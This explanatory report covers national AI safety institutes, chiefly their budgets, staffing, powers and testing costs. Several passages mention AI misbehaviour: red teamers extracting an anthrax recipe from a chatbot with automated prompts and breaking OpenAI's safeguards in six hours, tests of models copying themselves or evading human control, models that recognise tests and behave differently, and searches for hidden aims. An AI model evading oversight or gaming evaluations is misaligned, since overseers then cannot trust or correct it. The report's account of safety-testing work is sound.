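# Funding of national AI safety institutes and its effect on their influence

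## What national AI safety institutes are and how governments pay for them

A national AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than ten governments have now founded or announced one. The models they test are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most safety testing took place inside those companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. British ministers added that some tests, such as those on weapons, require secret knowledge that only a government has.

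The budgets of national AI safety institutes differ by a factor of ten or more. Whether a larger budget gives an institute more say over how companies and governments handle AI depends a good deal on the institute's purpose and powers.

### What the institutes do

Testing AI models is the core of a safety institute's work. In May 2026 The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, described four testers in London trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused their direct questions, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Specialists call this method red teaming. The tester acts as an attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The same team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers tell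 the company what they found, and the company tries to repair the fault and reports back. Pre-release testing is the most useful kind because the company can still fix a fault before anyone exploits it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, studies how criminals or terrorists could misuse AI models. It also tests whether a model can carry out AI research alone, copy itself or evade human control.

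The institutes do more than test models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, sorts the activities of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes developing better testing methods; AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, and funds outside scientists. Standards are mostly voluntary written guidance for companies. The American body, for instance, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a NIST draft about how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Cooperation covers exchanges between governments, companies and researchers. Much of it is advice, such as AISI's briefings to British policymakers and allied governments on what new models can do.

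The mix depends partly on where a government has put its institute. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the hosts. The American institute is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, and the British one is in a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. South Korea chose a state-funded electronics research institute as host, and Singapore chose a university.

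### What most of them cannot do

None of this gives an institute power over a company. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. The American body works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

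*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws and public bodies of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI. Only one of these, the European Union's AI Office, can act on its findings, because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine companies. Schwab and colleagues concluded that the others lack authority rather than capability. When the Australian government announced its institute, Information Age reported that it would ensure AI companies comply with Australian law, but Schwab and colleagues count it among the bodies without enforcement powers.

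Outside the EU, developers usually give institutes access to their models voluntarily and can legally refuse. Eight major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let AISI check their products before launch, but The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, later reported that the institute had difficulty getting access. An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason not to offend them, and IAPS reports that some critics worry closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

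### How they spread, and how they changed their names

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. The same week, the US Commerce Department announced that NIST would lead an American counterpart (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The American institute's tasks came from an executive order that President Biden had just signed, and no act of Congress authorized it. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024.

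On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories praised the bodies that already existed and declared a shared ambition to build an international network among them. The statement does not commit them to a budget or to founding an institute. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members included Kenya, although it had not signed the statement. Germany and Italy were signatories but not among the first members.

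Canada launched its institute the same month. Australia announced one in November 2025. Germany's National Security Council decided to set one up in 2026, and Malaysia announced its own in July of that year. According to The New York Times, France, India and China have similar bodies.

The two oldest institutes have changed their names. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also added a team on criminal misuse.

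The American changes went further, at least on paper. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (the Canadian institute has the same initials). Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to write the centre into law, told a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions" across both administrations, MeriTalk reported. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing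 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its task list is almost word for word the same as CAISI's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### How public money reaches an institute

Governments have several ways of paying for such a body. They differ in how long the money lasts and in who can stop it.

In the United States, Congress provides money through laws called appropriations, each of which normally covers one fiscal year. The 2024 appropriation included $10 million to set up the new institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Another kind of law, an authorization, can establish a body or set how much Congress may give it, but provides no money. When Congress fails to agree on an appropriation in time, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps spending at last year's level. This can leave a young body short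 of money, because its work may have doubled since that level was set.

Britain sets its departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review, and each department then divides its share among the bodies under it. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and speaks of long-term commitments. Canada promised an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Multi-year promises help with recruitment, because scientists who leave companies want to know that their new jobs will still exist in two years. Such promises can come with conditions. In 2023 British ministers undertook to maintain the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much.

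A one-off sum does not guarantee funding for the following year. Britain started the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial investment of £100 million, and ministers had to make a second decision to turn it into yearly funding. An institute can also borrow. Some governments keep revolving funds, from which an agency draws money for a project and repays it from later budgets. The US Congress created one in 2017, the Technology Modernization Fund, to help agencies replace old computer systems. A loan can arrive sooner than the next appropriation, but repaying it leaves the agency with less to spend later.

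Governments sometimes give the money to a host institution. More than half of the Canadian sum, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the institute's programme for independent scientists. That money supports university research and adds little to the government's own testing staff. Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which is funded by a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before any AI safety institute existed. The grant also covers the centre's other work on trust technologies, so S$50 million is the most the institute could have received from it.

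Institutes also receive in-kind contributions, meaning staff, computing or model credits instead of money. AISI has priority access to the state's AI supercomputers, which would be expensive to rent, and the British government planned from the start to take staff on secondment from companies. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, separate from AISI, as CNA reported in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Such credits are hard to value because the giver sets the price, which may be well above the cost of serving the requests. The recipient also can't use them to pay salaries.

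Companies also give cash. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a research fund that AISI leads, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI tests OpenAI's models, so this pledge differs from a finance ministry's grant, even if the money goes to outside researchers.

### Announced totals, annual budgets and spending

Because governments fund institutes in so many ways, a single budget figure is rarely enough to describe an institute's funding. In a hypothetical case, a government announces 120 million for a new institute over four years, made up of 100 million in cash and 20 million in time on a state supercomputer, valued at list price. The finance ministry lets the yearly cash amount rise as the institute grows.

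| Year | Cash budget (millions) | Cash spent (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 |
| 4 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 92 |

In the first year the institute cannot fill its posts and spends only 6 million. Depending on the country's rules, it may carry the remaining 4 million forward or have to give it back. Dividing the announced total by four gives 30 million a year, which matches neither the budget nor the spending of any year in the table. A neighbouring institute that receives a flat 20 million a year and spends all of it would spend more than three times as much in the first year, even though its annual budget is only a sixth of the announced 120 million.

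Funding comparisons can be misleading when they set a total for several years beside an annual budget. The New York Times compared £360 million of government backing for AISI, about $480 million, with roughly $10 million for the US centre "this year". That suggests a ratio of 48 to 1, but the British figure covers several years. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), compared annual budgets and put the American one at about an eighth of the British. The period also matters for the additional £120 million for AISI that AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026. Added to AISI's annual budget of £66 million, it would nearly triple that budget if spent in one year, but raise it by less than half if spread over four.

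### Capacity and influence

Funding pays directly for capacity, which is what an institute can do by itself, such as hiring people who know how to attack a model, running tests and publishing results. Influence is a change in what others do. An AI company can repair a safeguard, delay a release or hand over a model early. The institute's own government can write a rule or change what it buys. Another government can adopt a test or copy the whole institution. For example, the industry association Bitkom describes Germany's planned institute as explicitly modelled on AISI, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

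The anthrax test shows the difference between capacity and influence. The institute needed capacity to get the recipe out of the chatbot. It has had influence only if the company then fixes the fault and would not have done so anyway. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company would have fixed it anyway, since the large developers have their own safety teams looking for the same faults.

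Access to models is part of an institute's capacity, because testers cannot work without it. It is also a sign of influence, because companies decide whether to grant it, so an institute that obtains it has already changed what a company does. Access can also change for reasons unrelated to money. In September 2026 AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. Press reports that month claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, in the same financial year, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan did not name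 every model, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

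## How large the budgets are

Britain's AISI has by far the largest known budget of any national AI safety institute, at £60 million for the 2026/27 financial year. In October 2026 British ministers promised it a further £120 million. The American centre gets $10 million a year. Figures for other institutes are older and less precise, and some governments had not announced a budget when think tanks compared them in 2024.

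### From an announcement to a yearly sum

Governments announce these budgets in different forms, so a fair comparison requires converting them to annual averages. Canada's C$50 million over five years, for example, averages C$10 million a year. Comparing totals instead can change the ranking of countries. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranked the United States behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore on the total money announced, but the American budget was "middling at best" when each total was averaged over its years.

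CIFAR's C$27 million share of the Canadian total comes to C$5.4 million a year, which leaves about C$4.6 million a year for the government's side of the institute. That smaller sum is the better guide to how many testers the government can employ. The full C$10 million a year is fairer for comparison with Britain, because the usual British figure also includes money the AI Security Institute gives away, which it reports as more than £15 million in grant funding.

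An institute's budget can be harder to separate from that of its host organization. Singapore's S$50 million covers the whole Digital Trust Centre, so it is only an upper limit on the institute's budget. For the EU, Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives €46.5 million as the initial budget of the AI Office, of which the safety unit is only one part. The European Commission moved this money from existing budgets and did not specify how long it was to last. The Center for AI Policy assumed five years, and the EU's annual figure depends entirely on that assumption.

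The British Budget of October 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Another country might give that job to its safety institute, but Britain funds the unit through a separate budget line, so the £40 million does not count as AISI's money.

This section converts budgets to US dollars at market exchange rates. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. AFP gave the same sum as S$205.2 million, which makes a Singapore dollar worth about 78 US cents. The rate for the Canadian dollar is 72 US cents, which CSIS used in 2024, and the rate for the euro is $1.10, roughly its value that year. Mixing rates from different dates introduces an error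 of a few per cent. Singapore's grant, for instance, was worth $37 million in the 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations and is worth about $39 million at the newer rate. An error of that size hardly matters when one budget is eight times another. A more serious problem is that market rates understate what a budget buys where salaries are low, as in Kenya or India.

The budget totals exclude in-kind contributions, the most important of which for AISI is time on the state's AI supercomputers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the ministry's settlement included £240 million for AISI and, separately, a twentyfold expansion of the national AI Research Resource, the public computing capacity for AI research. AISI's computing power can therefore grow a great deal while its budget stays the same.

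Company contributions are also separate from AISI's budget. OpenAI's £5.6 million is part of a fund of over £27 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control, according to the UK government. The model credits for the biosecurity initiative are separate too, but are easy to count as AISI funding by mistake because they were in the same announcement as its extra £120 million.

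### The budgets side by side

The British figures come from the research plans to 2029/30 that DSIT (2025), AISI's parent ministry, published. The American figures come from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A dash means that the 2024 surveys contain no separate figure for the country, though its government may have published one since.

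| Body | Amount and period | Average per year | In US dollars | What to bear in mind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI | £66m, 2025/26 | £66m | $88m | Supercomputer time is in kind and extra | DSIT |
| UK, AISI | £240m, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | $80m | As above; excludes the £120m of October 2026 | DSIT |
| US centre | $10m, 2026 | $10m | $10m | About $15m with half of a two-year loan | Transformer |
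| Canada | C$50m, five years from 2024 | C$10m | $7m | More than half goes to CIFAR | Government of Canada |
| Singapore | S$50m, from October 2022 | At most S$10m, if over five years | At most $8m | Covers the whole Digital Trust Centre | Digital Trust Centre |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m, initial budget, 2024 | €9.3m, if over five years | $10m | Covers the whole office; safety unit not separate | Centre for Future Generations |
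| Japan | – | – | – | Not yet announced in September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| France | – | – | – | Not yet announced in September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| South Korea | – | – | – | Still planning its institute in September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| Australia | – | – | – | Announced its institute in November 2025 | – |
| India | – | – | – | Outside the 2024 surveys | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | Had not said in 2024 whether it would found one | CSIS |

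CSIS gives a rough estimate for the missing rows. In late 2024, it put the annual budgets of the Network's members at around $10 million each, with Britain as the main exception. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with officials, and some of the institutes were still hiring their first staff, so it is a poor guide to what Japan or South Korea spends now.

The American budget is similar to those of Canada, Singapore and the EU, which are each between $7 million and $10 million a year, though two of those three figures are ceilings. Britain is the outlier. The American figure looks small relative to the size of the country and its AI industry, which a table of budgets doesn't show.

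The British figures are plans, and DSIT says its actual spending may differ because it wants to be free to move money between years and programmes. AISI's budget falls by 9 per cent to £60 million in 2026/27 and stays there through 2029/30, a level that DSIT describes as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 per cent, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. Until October 2026, the world's largest AI safety institute budget was therefore set to decline slowly in real terms, although DSIT's total research budget was set to grow faster than prices.

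### Six times or eight times

In July 2026 Transformer wrote that AISI had "almost six times" the funding of the American centre. In November the Associated Press put the American centre's funding at an eighth of AISI's, in a story that also appeared on ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither outlet published its calculation, but choosing between two years of British funding and two totals for American funding is enough to produce both ratios.

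| AISI budget | US centre at $10m | US centre at $15m |
|---|---|---|
| £66m ($88m), 2025/26 | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60m ($80m), 2026/27 | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer's ratio fits the larger British budget and the larger American one. Transformer puts the American total at about $15 million, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund. The Associated Press ratio fits £60 million and the appropriation alone. The exchange rate affects the ratio much less than the choice of either budget figure does. At $1.30 to the pound, the ratio of 8.0 becomes 7.8.

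Britain's financial year begins in April and the American one in October, so the American fiscal year 2026 covers the second half of Britain's 2025/26 and the first half of 2026/27. AISI's budgets for those two British years average £63 million, or $84 million. That is 8.4 times the American appropriation for fiscal year 2026, or 5.6 times the appropriation and loan together.

The loan belongs in a comparison of what the two bodies can do this year, because the centre can spend the money now, but not in a comparison of what the two governments have committed, because the centre has to pay it back. If the centre repaid $2 million a year out of an unchanged $10 million, it would have $8 million to spend, and AISI's £60 million would be worth ten times that.

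All of these ratios leave out AISI's supercomputer time, which would widen the gap if anyone put a price on it.

### Adding the extra £120 million

Both ratios leave out the additional money for AISI in the October Budget. HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment" in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but did not divide it by year. techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and the breakdown of the AI package in its *Budget Bytes* (2026) does not divide the sum by year either. The £120 million is half of what DSIT had planned for the four years to 2029/30.

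The table adds this money to the planned £60 million a year, under four assumptions about how long it will last. It keeps the American centre's budget at $10 million and leaves out the loan, which covers only two years.

| Years over which AISI spends the £120m | AISI budget in those years | In US dollars | Multiple of the US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 2027/28 | £180m | $241m | 24 |
| Two years, 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £120m | $161m | 16 |
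| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £100m | $134m | 13 |
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £90m | $121m | 12 |

The first line is the least likely, because AISI would have to triple in a year and then shrink back. The fourth assumes that the institute can spend a full year's share in 2026/27, although only five months of that year remained after the Budget. The choice between two years and three depends on whether the money is for day-to-day or capital spending, because HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and capital budgets until 2029/30. AISI's existing plan runs to 2029/30, so three years is a reasonable assumption. On that assumption, AISI's budget is about 13 times the American one.

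The ratio of 48 to 1 from The New York Times' figures needs the same correction. The £360 million matches the £240 million that DSIT had planned for four years plus the new £120 million. Over four years, that is £90 million a year, which lowers the ratio to 12 to 1.

Congress could narrow the gap just as quickly. According to Transformer, a House bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize up to $20 million for the centre. At that level, a British budget of £100 million would be about seven times the American one. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, which would bring the two bodies almost level. Under either proposal, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

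### How the picture has changed since 2024

The 2024 surveys are now mainly useful as a baseline. CSIS put AISI's budget at about £50 million a year ($65 million at the time), which was 6.5 times the American $10 million. The Centre for Future Generations listed the British taskforce's one-off £100 million beside the same single year of American funding, so the ratio of about 13 that its figures suggest was misleading. If the extra £120 million lasts three years, that ratio will be about right from 2027.

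Britain accounts for nearly all of that change. Its annual figure rose from about £50 million to £66 million, dipped to £60 million and may now reach £100 million. The American appropriation was $10 million in both 2024 and 2026. According to CSIS, the Biden administration requested another $47.7 million for fiscal year 2025 for the centre and related work on AI research, standards and testing. Even half of that would have more than tripled the centre's budget, but the centre received no lasting increase, and the loan is the only addition that Transformer counts.

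Canada's figure has not changed, though in 2024 CSIS could not yet say how many years the C$50 million covered.

### Budgets and the size of the economy

A budget of $10 million is a larger commitment for Canada than for the United States. Dividing each budget by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusts for this and needs no exchange rate, because both amounts are in the same currency. This section uses round GDP figures for 2025: about £3 trillion for Britain, $30 trillion for the United States, C$3 trillion for Canada, S$0.7 trillion for Singapore and €18 trillion for the EU.

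Britain's planned £60 million comes to £20 for every £1 million of GDP. On the same measure, Singapore's ceiling is about S$14, Canada's budget C$3.30, the EU's roughly 50 cents and the American one 33 cents. Britain's budget is therefore about 60 times the American one relative to GDP, compared with eight times in absolute terms. Canada's budget is smaller than the American one but ten times as large relative to GDP.

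An institute's budget as a share of GDP is evidence of how highly a government prioritizes it, but it is a poor measure of what the institute can do. Getting past a given chatbot's safeguards takes much the same skill and computing power in Singapore as in Washington, so a small country has to spend a much larger share of its GDP to get the same result. Kenya's economy is about a thirtieth the size of Britain's, so Kenya would have to spend about thirty times the British share of GDP to match AISI's budget.

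Although AISI's budget is a large share of GDP compared with those of other institutes, it is the smallest of the nine budget lines in DSIT's research plans. AISI gets £240 million over four years, about 0.4 per cent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT expects to spend on research in that period. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets more than twice as much.

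The Center for AI Policy preferred to judge budgets against the money a country invests in AI. It argued that the United States invests far more than any other country with a safety institute, so its spending on safety fails to match its spending on progress. This is a fair point about responsibility, since the country that gains most from an industry might be expected to pay most towards checking it. But investment is a weaker measure of workload. AISI spends much of its time on American models, and a new model from a Californian company gives it about as much to test as it gives the American institute.

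### Budgets and the spending of the companies

The companies whose models the institutes test spend far more than the institutes do. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts last year's operating expenses at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, at more than $12 billion. The article does not give a source for the figure, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude. AISI's planned £60 million is about 0.7 per cent of that amount, and the American centre's budget is less than 0.1 per cent. An extra £40 million a year would bring AISI's budget to just over 1 per cent.

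The ratio of company spending to institute budgets is informative where the two compete for the same resources. A company with $12 billion to spend can outbid any institute for a researcher or computing time, and tripling AISI's budget would not change that. If company spending keeps rising, an institute budget that stays flat until 2030 will buy a shrinking share of the talent and chips.

The ratio between an institute's budget and a developer's is a poor guide to how well the institute can test. Most of a developer's costs come from training models and running them for customers, and a tester has to do neither. AISI's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, though its budget is tiny beside any large developer's. A small team can find faults that a much richer one has missed because an attacker needs only one of the many ways in that the company has to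 defend against.

A better comparison is between an institute's budget and what a company spends on testing its own models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic's total does not show that spending separately, so the percentages here are hypothetical. If the company spent 1 per cent of its operating expenses on such tests, that would be $120 million. AISI's budget would be two-thirds as large and the American centre's about a twelfth. At 5 per cent, or $600 million, AISI's budget would be about 13 per cent as large and the American centre's less than 2 per cent. Across that range, AISI has enough money to check a good part of a company's work, while the American centre has to choose a few tests and leave the rest to the company.

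## What the money buys: staff, computing, tests and grants

Most of a national AI safety institute's budget goes on people, so what it can test depends first on what each employee costs. A simple sum covers nearly all of the spending:

*budget = staff × full cost per head + security, premises and other overheads + computing and model use + outside contracts and grants*

In 2026 IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated a budget for the US centre. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, which gives about $350,000 a year per employee. It then added 10 per cent for other overheads. To that subtotal it added 8 per cent for computing and 10 per cent for contracts and grants.

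The table applies these ratios to $10 million and £60 million. The British column uses the American ratios, so it is only a rough guide. Its salary of £110,000 is the midpoint of the third of five pay levels in the AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

| | US centre, $10m | AISI, £60m |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $195,200 | £110,000 |
| Full cost per head | $350,000 | £198,000 |
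| Number of staff | 22 | 233 |
| Staff costs | $7.7m | £46m |
| Other overheads | $0.8m | £5m |
| Computing and model use | $0.7m | £4m |
| Contracts and grants | $0.8m | £5m |

AISI's budget is eight times the American one but pays for more than ten times as many people, because £110,000 is only about $147,000.

IFP uses one salary for everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists. NIST (2025) advertised a research post at the centre for between $120,579 and $195,200. At the middle of that range, $10 million would pay for 27 people. At IFP's higher salary, the $15 million the centre has, including its loan, would pay for 33.

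### How many people the institutes employ

The fullest comparison of headcounts is in Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the country's own institute.

| Body | Staff | Date of figure | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI | More than 200, including 90 specialists | September 2025 | 300 | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| UK, AISI | About 100 | May 2026 | – | The New York Times |
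| US centre | About 30 | 2024 | 80 | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Japan | 31, some of whom also hold another post | April 2026 | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028, eventually 200 | Japan's Cabinet Office |

The two British figures are hard to reconcile. AISI is unlikely to have lost half its staff in eight months without anyone reporting it, so The New York Times may have counted only technical staff, which would fit the Cabinet Office's figure of 90 specialists. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times the staff of the US centre, which fits staff numbers of about 100 and 30. If AISI has 200, either Transformer's ratio is much too low or the US centre has grown to around 60 staff, which its budget would hardly cover.

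The calculation matches both headcounts fairly well if AISI has more than 200 people. If it has only 100, it must be spending far more per person on computing, contractors or grants than assumed in the table.

### Why recruitment is the tightest limit

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the US centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". His reason was recruitment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said government finds it hard to hire anyone, and even harder to hire people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more at a company. He wanted the centre to attract such people for "tours of duty", limited spells in government before they return to industry or a university.

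Kratsios did not say how much this would cost. Jay Obernolte, the congressman questioning him, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year. A month earlier Obernolte had withdrawn an amendment for that sum, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

Both governments have already stretched their pay rules. AISI adds a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. A researcher at its third level gets a base of £58,040 and an allowance of roughly £47,000 to £57,000. At the top level the allowance is larger than the base, and the two total £145,000. AISI pays its pension contribution of 28.97 per cent only on the base, which saves it about £15,000 a year on a researcher who earns £110,000 and makes the package less generous than the headline salary suggests.

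NIST has its own pay system, which ties pay to performance. To pay more than the $195,200 ceiling, the US centre has to use special authorities for senior scientists or for posts outside the normal competitive service, and IFP thinks it will need to do so for team leaders. The highest salary in AISI's advert is worth about $194,000, almost the same as the US ceiling. A company that offered $400,000 would be paying about twice either amount, before any shares.

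More money would help the US centre here, but not by much at its present size. Raising the pay of 22 people by $100,000 each would cost $2.2 million a year, more than a fifth of the appropriation, without adding any testers.

Security rules shrink the pool of candidates further. NIST requires all the centre's employees to be US citizens. One of its cyber posts in 2026 was open only to people who already held a top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material. NIST filled that post under an authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", which let it skip the usual ranking of applicants. This speeds up hiring but does not increase the number of people who understand both language models and classified hacking techniques.

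The AI Security Institute (AISI) can recruit more widely. It opens technical posts to almost all nationalities and sponsors visas, according to its *Careers* page. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times. Security clearances still limit what foreign recruits can do. The middle levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level at least ten. A researcher who moves from California can start attacking chatbots at once but may wait years for access to the secret material needed to make some government tests worthwhile.

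Tours of duty make the pay gap easier to accept, since a scientist gives up a company salary for two years rather than for a career. They also bring in people with recent knowledge of how companies build models. But short stays mean high turnover. If the average stay is two years, an institute of 30 has to replace 15 people every year. If each newcomer needs three months to become useful, the institute loses an eighth of the working time it pays for.

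AISI seems to have moved away from short contracts. In April 2024, an AI Safety Institute advert offered temporary posts, loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* advert offered a permanent contract. Two adverts don't prove a general policy, but one would expect a body that wants to keep experienced staff to offer permanent posts. Senior people have still left. The careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

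NIST could extend the appointment for the American cyber post up to four years. The appointment could also include a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless someone certified in writing that keeping the employee served the public interest. That gives a candidate with a secure offer from a company another reason to hesitate.

Japan relies partly on officials from other ministries. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend staff to its institute for one to two years, and it planned to borrow 13 people. They would work on areas including administration, security and guidelines for particular industries. The institute was also hiring researchers. In December 2025 the governing party had asked for freedom to pay outside experts more than civil servants earn, which suggests that Japan had the same problem with pay as Britain and the United States.

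### What a serious test costs

Testers could evaluate an early chatbot cheaply by sending it a list of questions and marking the answers. Current models work as agents for hours or days. To find out whether one can break into a company's network, testers need a realistic imitation of that network, many attempts, and someone who can tell why an attempt failed.

IFP estimates that a fully equipped American centre with a budget of $84 million would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards. It would spend another $13.7 million on running the evaluations and following the progress of AI around the world. These sums cover whole teams but exclude support staff and computing.

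Running a test also takes skilled labour. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so testers have to try several versions of the scaffolding to find out what the model can do. They then have to check the test records, since a model may have failed because the question was faulty or succeeded by trying every possible answer. According to IFP, this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning.

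The cost of testing an agent can grow quickly. Suppose testers give an agent 50 tasks and ten attempts at each, with each attempt lasting eight hours and the model costing $20 an hour to run. The 500 attempts would cost $80,000 in model use. Running them with each of three kinds of scaffolding would bring the total to $240,000. The $0.7 million left for computing in the budget calculation for the US centre would cover fewer than three such tests a year at full price. AISI's £4 million would cover about 22.

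Labour can cost as much as the model. If a specialist who charges roughly $200 an hour spends an hour reading the record of each of the first 500 attempts, the reading costs about $100,000. Testers can reduce this cost by reading only a sample or by using another model to pick out suspicious records, but either method may miss an important attempt.

Some useful tests cost less than this. The six-hour attack on OpenAI's chatbot was cheap mainly because Davies's team already had the skill and the software. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. AISI could not have built its tests in that time, so the cost of the report includes years of earlier work.

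IFP seems optimistic in assuming that an institute can use a set of tests for many years before making major changes. An institute learns little from a test once every new model passes it, and AISI's advert describes models that may recognise a test and behave differently during it. IFP also expects the cost of developing tests to fall after the first wave. If tests stop being useful after one or two years, that cost will not fall, and a small institute will spend most of its time replacing old tests.

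### Free computing and free access

Institutes don't pay for all the computing they use. AISI promises recruits "ample compute" and access to several companies' models before release. Free computing would matter even more to the small American centre, because getting one large test for free would be worth a third of its yearly computing budget.

The expansion of Britain's public computing capacity helps AISI most with research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A public supercomputer cannot run the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google unless the company hands over the model, which companies rarely do. Testers normally send requests for those models to the company's own servers, and the company decides whether to charge for them, even if the testers' own computing is free.

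AISI does a good deal of such research. Its model transparency team looks inside open-weight models for signs of hidden aims, and the team's advert mentions work on models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This work takes far more hardware than sending questions to a chatbot, but AISI can still do it when a company refuses access.

Other agencies can save an institute money. IFP expects the US centre to share the development of chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the experts. Agencies can also lend the centre staff without charge or buy tests from it. IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and thinks they would not be enough even for a limited version of the centre.

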